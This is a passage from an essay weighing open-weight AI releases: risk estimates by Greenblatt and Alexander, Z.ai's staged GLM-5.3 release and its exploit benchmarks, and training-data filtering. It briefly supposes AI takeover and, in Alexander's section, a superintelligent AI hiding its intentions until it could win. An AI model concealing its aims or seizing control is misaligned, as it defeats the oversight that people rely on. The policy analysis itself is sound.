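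On those figures alone, he would oppose the releases. But he guesses that they do more good than harm because they reduce a larger risk, that of AI systems taking over. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that dies from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. He thinks open weights reduce the larger risk by letting researchers outside the companies retrain models freely and study their internals, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

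A 20% expected loss from an AI catastrophe is about 1.6 billion people. Open models would make up for 100,000 deaths if each year of releases cut that loss by one part in 16,000. For someone who puts the expected loss at 0.1%, or about 8 million people, the releases would have to cut it by more than 1%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and less about open weights.

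Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases. He says they would cause many deaths for an uncertain gain, and thinks a company that made one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial third party had made the decision. But he advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against them. His view would change once open models could greatly speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He would probably also oppose open models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

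The benefits he describes also shrink once a capable open model exists. Safety researchers can already retrain that model and look inside it, so a second of the same quality helps them much less. He says the benefits would be substantially lower if AI companies gave researchers better access to closed models. A developer that withholds a model but lets outside researchers work with its weights would preserve much of what he values.

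### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, says he is neutral on open weights. He argues that people worried about AI shouldn't put political effort into preventing open releases. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so he thinks urging action in advance is worth the effort only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

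He thinks a superintelligent AI passes that test because it would hide its intentions until it could win, while criminals with open models fail it. If they use the models for hacking, he expects some billions of dollars in damage, after which governments will step in. He expects the same with biological attacks. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. He thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would make governments panic and ban everything. He also sees value in people owning their AI outright instead of depending on a few companies.

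Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one while the models are only moderately dangerous. He replies that better models will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone will get people's attention.

A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that none occurs within t years is

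e^(−λt)

| Attempts that people would notice as AI-assisted | Nine doublings in 9 months | Nine doublings in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 69% | 22% |
| Two a year | 22% | 0.2% |

(The rates are invented.) Alexander's plan works in the bottom right corner and fails in the top left.

The median number of deaths is a poor guide when nearly all the expected harm comes from rare pandemics, as it does in Greenblatt's estimate. A ban after the first attack also can't remove the model that made the attack possible. It can only keep the baseline from rising further, so the plan assumes that this model is not already too dangerous to remain available.

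Alexander's argument also concerns political campaigns, and a company that withholds its own weights doesn't use up the goodwill he wants to save, so he gives it no reason to publish. But if he is right that others will publish regardless and that governments will act only after an attack, withholding one of several equivalent models wouldn't change much either.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

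A developer can release a model in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings, and then wider access opened through an API. The weights came out after about two weeks of safety evaluations and strengthening, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters said that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

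Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. The card's results suggest that the model's ability to exploit flaws, more than its ability to find them, justified a delay in releasing the weights. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 was only about a point ahead of DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro. On ExploitGym, which requires a working attack, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 70 for Kimi K3 and 39 for GLM-5.2. So attackers may already have had an equally good open model for finding flaws, but probably not for exploiting them, where the delay gave defenders a head start.

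Two weeks, however, is probably too short for many organisations to install fixes for the more than 2,400 flaws that Z.ai reported its models had found, some of them in the Linux kernel. The company also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service. According to IlSoftware.it, the licence requires a security review for hosting companies above a certain revenue, which would not stop criminals.

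DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. It also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". On the other side, it notes that Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in the British and American institutes' tests, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on ExploitBench.

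Staged release is based on the idea that each stage gives defenders or researchers something before attackers have it. Thinking Machines describes what four kinds of access make possible, and an equivalent open model changes the value of each.

| Kind of access | What it makes possible | What remains when an equivalent is public |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted use for defenders | Finding and repairing flaws before attackers have the model | Little head start, because attackers have a similar model |
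| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Building detectors and repair tools | Help for teams without the hardware to train an open model |
| Full access to the weights for vetted researchers | Studying how the model works and fails | A check on this developer's claims |
| Monitored use by the public | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | All of it, since nobody can watch the use of the open equivalent |

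A developer whose model is only as good as an open one can still learn from its own service what misusers ask for, and can share that with people who defend against misuse of the open model.

Hosted fine-tuning is the nearest substitute for open weights. The provider keeps the weights while customers train the model on their own data. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says this captures most of the benefits of openness. The company concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the provider can still watch for abuse and close accounts. Customers remain dependent on the provider, however, and independence is one of the main things the signatories of the July letter want.

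### Smaller models and base models

A developer can also publish smaller models and withhold the largest one, much as OpenAI did for nine months with GPT-2. Z.ai published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under a permissive licence while still withholding the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3.

Releasing a small model first and withholding the large one is a reasonable way to keep an unusually dangerous ability from professional attackers, provided that no equivalent is public. When one is, that order is almost backwards, because the people denied the large model are mostly well-equipped teams who can download another. The small model also reaches ordinary users, who are more likely to have had nothing comparable.

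Withholding the large model also gives up benefits that only large models provide. AI Frontiers objected in 2025 that publishing only models behind the frontier leaves businesses and public agencies renting their most capable AI from a few companies. It proposed outside evaluations and a documented release decision instead of restrictions. If other developers publish large open models anyway, those customers don't have to rent, but they will use those developers' models, including ones from companies that test less.

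Withholding only the base model achieves even less, since the finished model already contains most of its knowledge. Danger can also come from later training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws. If Z.ai had published the finished GLM-5.3 and kept the base private, attackers would have received all of those gains. Withholding the finished model would have kept the gains from them until another team with enough computing power gave an open model similar training.

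### Training without hazardous material

Filtering changes the model itself, so it keeps working after publication. The developer removes documents about, say, dangerous viruses before pre-training, and the model never learns their contents. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, found that filtered models resist malicious fine-tuning and that filtering caused no loss on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a trained model forget have done worse, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of them.

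Thinking Machines argues that filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents. The company says this is still a hypothesis, since a model that reasons well may work out what its developer left out. Hacking draws more on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at legitimate work. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro lowered its score on Moonshot's hacking test by less than ten points.

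Filtering has other limits. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training documents produce which abilities, and OpenAI's filtering had little visible effect on how well gpt-oss did in biology. An attacker who has the missing documents can train the model on them. Greenblatt guesses that filtering or robust forgetting might therefore cut the risk to a half or a third.

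Later researchers have tried to keep the knowledge but make it separable. Tse and colleagues describe models that store selected abilities in modules during pre-training, so the developer can leave them out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Amodei describes work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

When an unfiltered equivalent is already public, filtering a new model does nothing to stop skilled misusers, who will use the unfiltered one. It does help with newcomers, who choose the new model because it is famous or easy to run. If filtering cuts their chance of success by two-thirds, the 6% increase in the example of reach falls to about 2%. Honest users outside the filtered field lose little, so filtering gives up far less than withholding and still reduces misuse by newcomers, the group for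 whom another release matters most.
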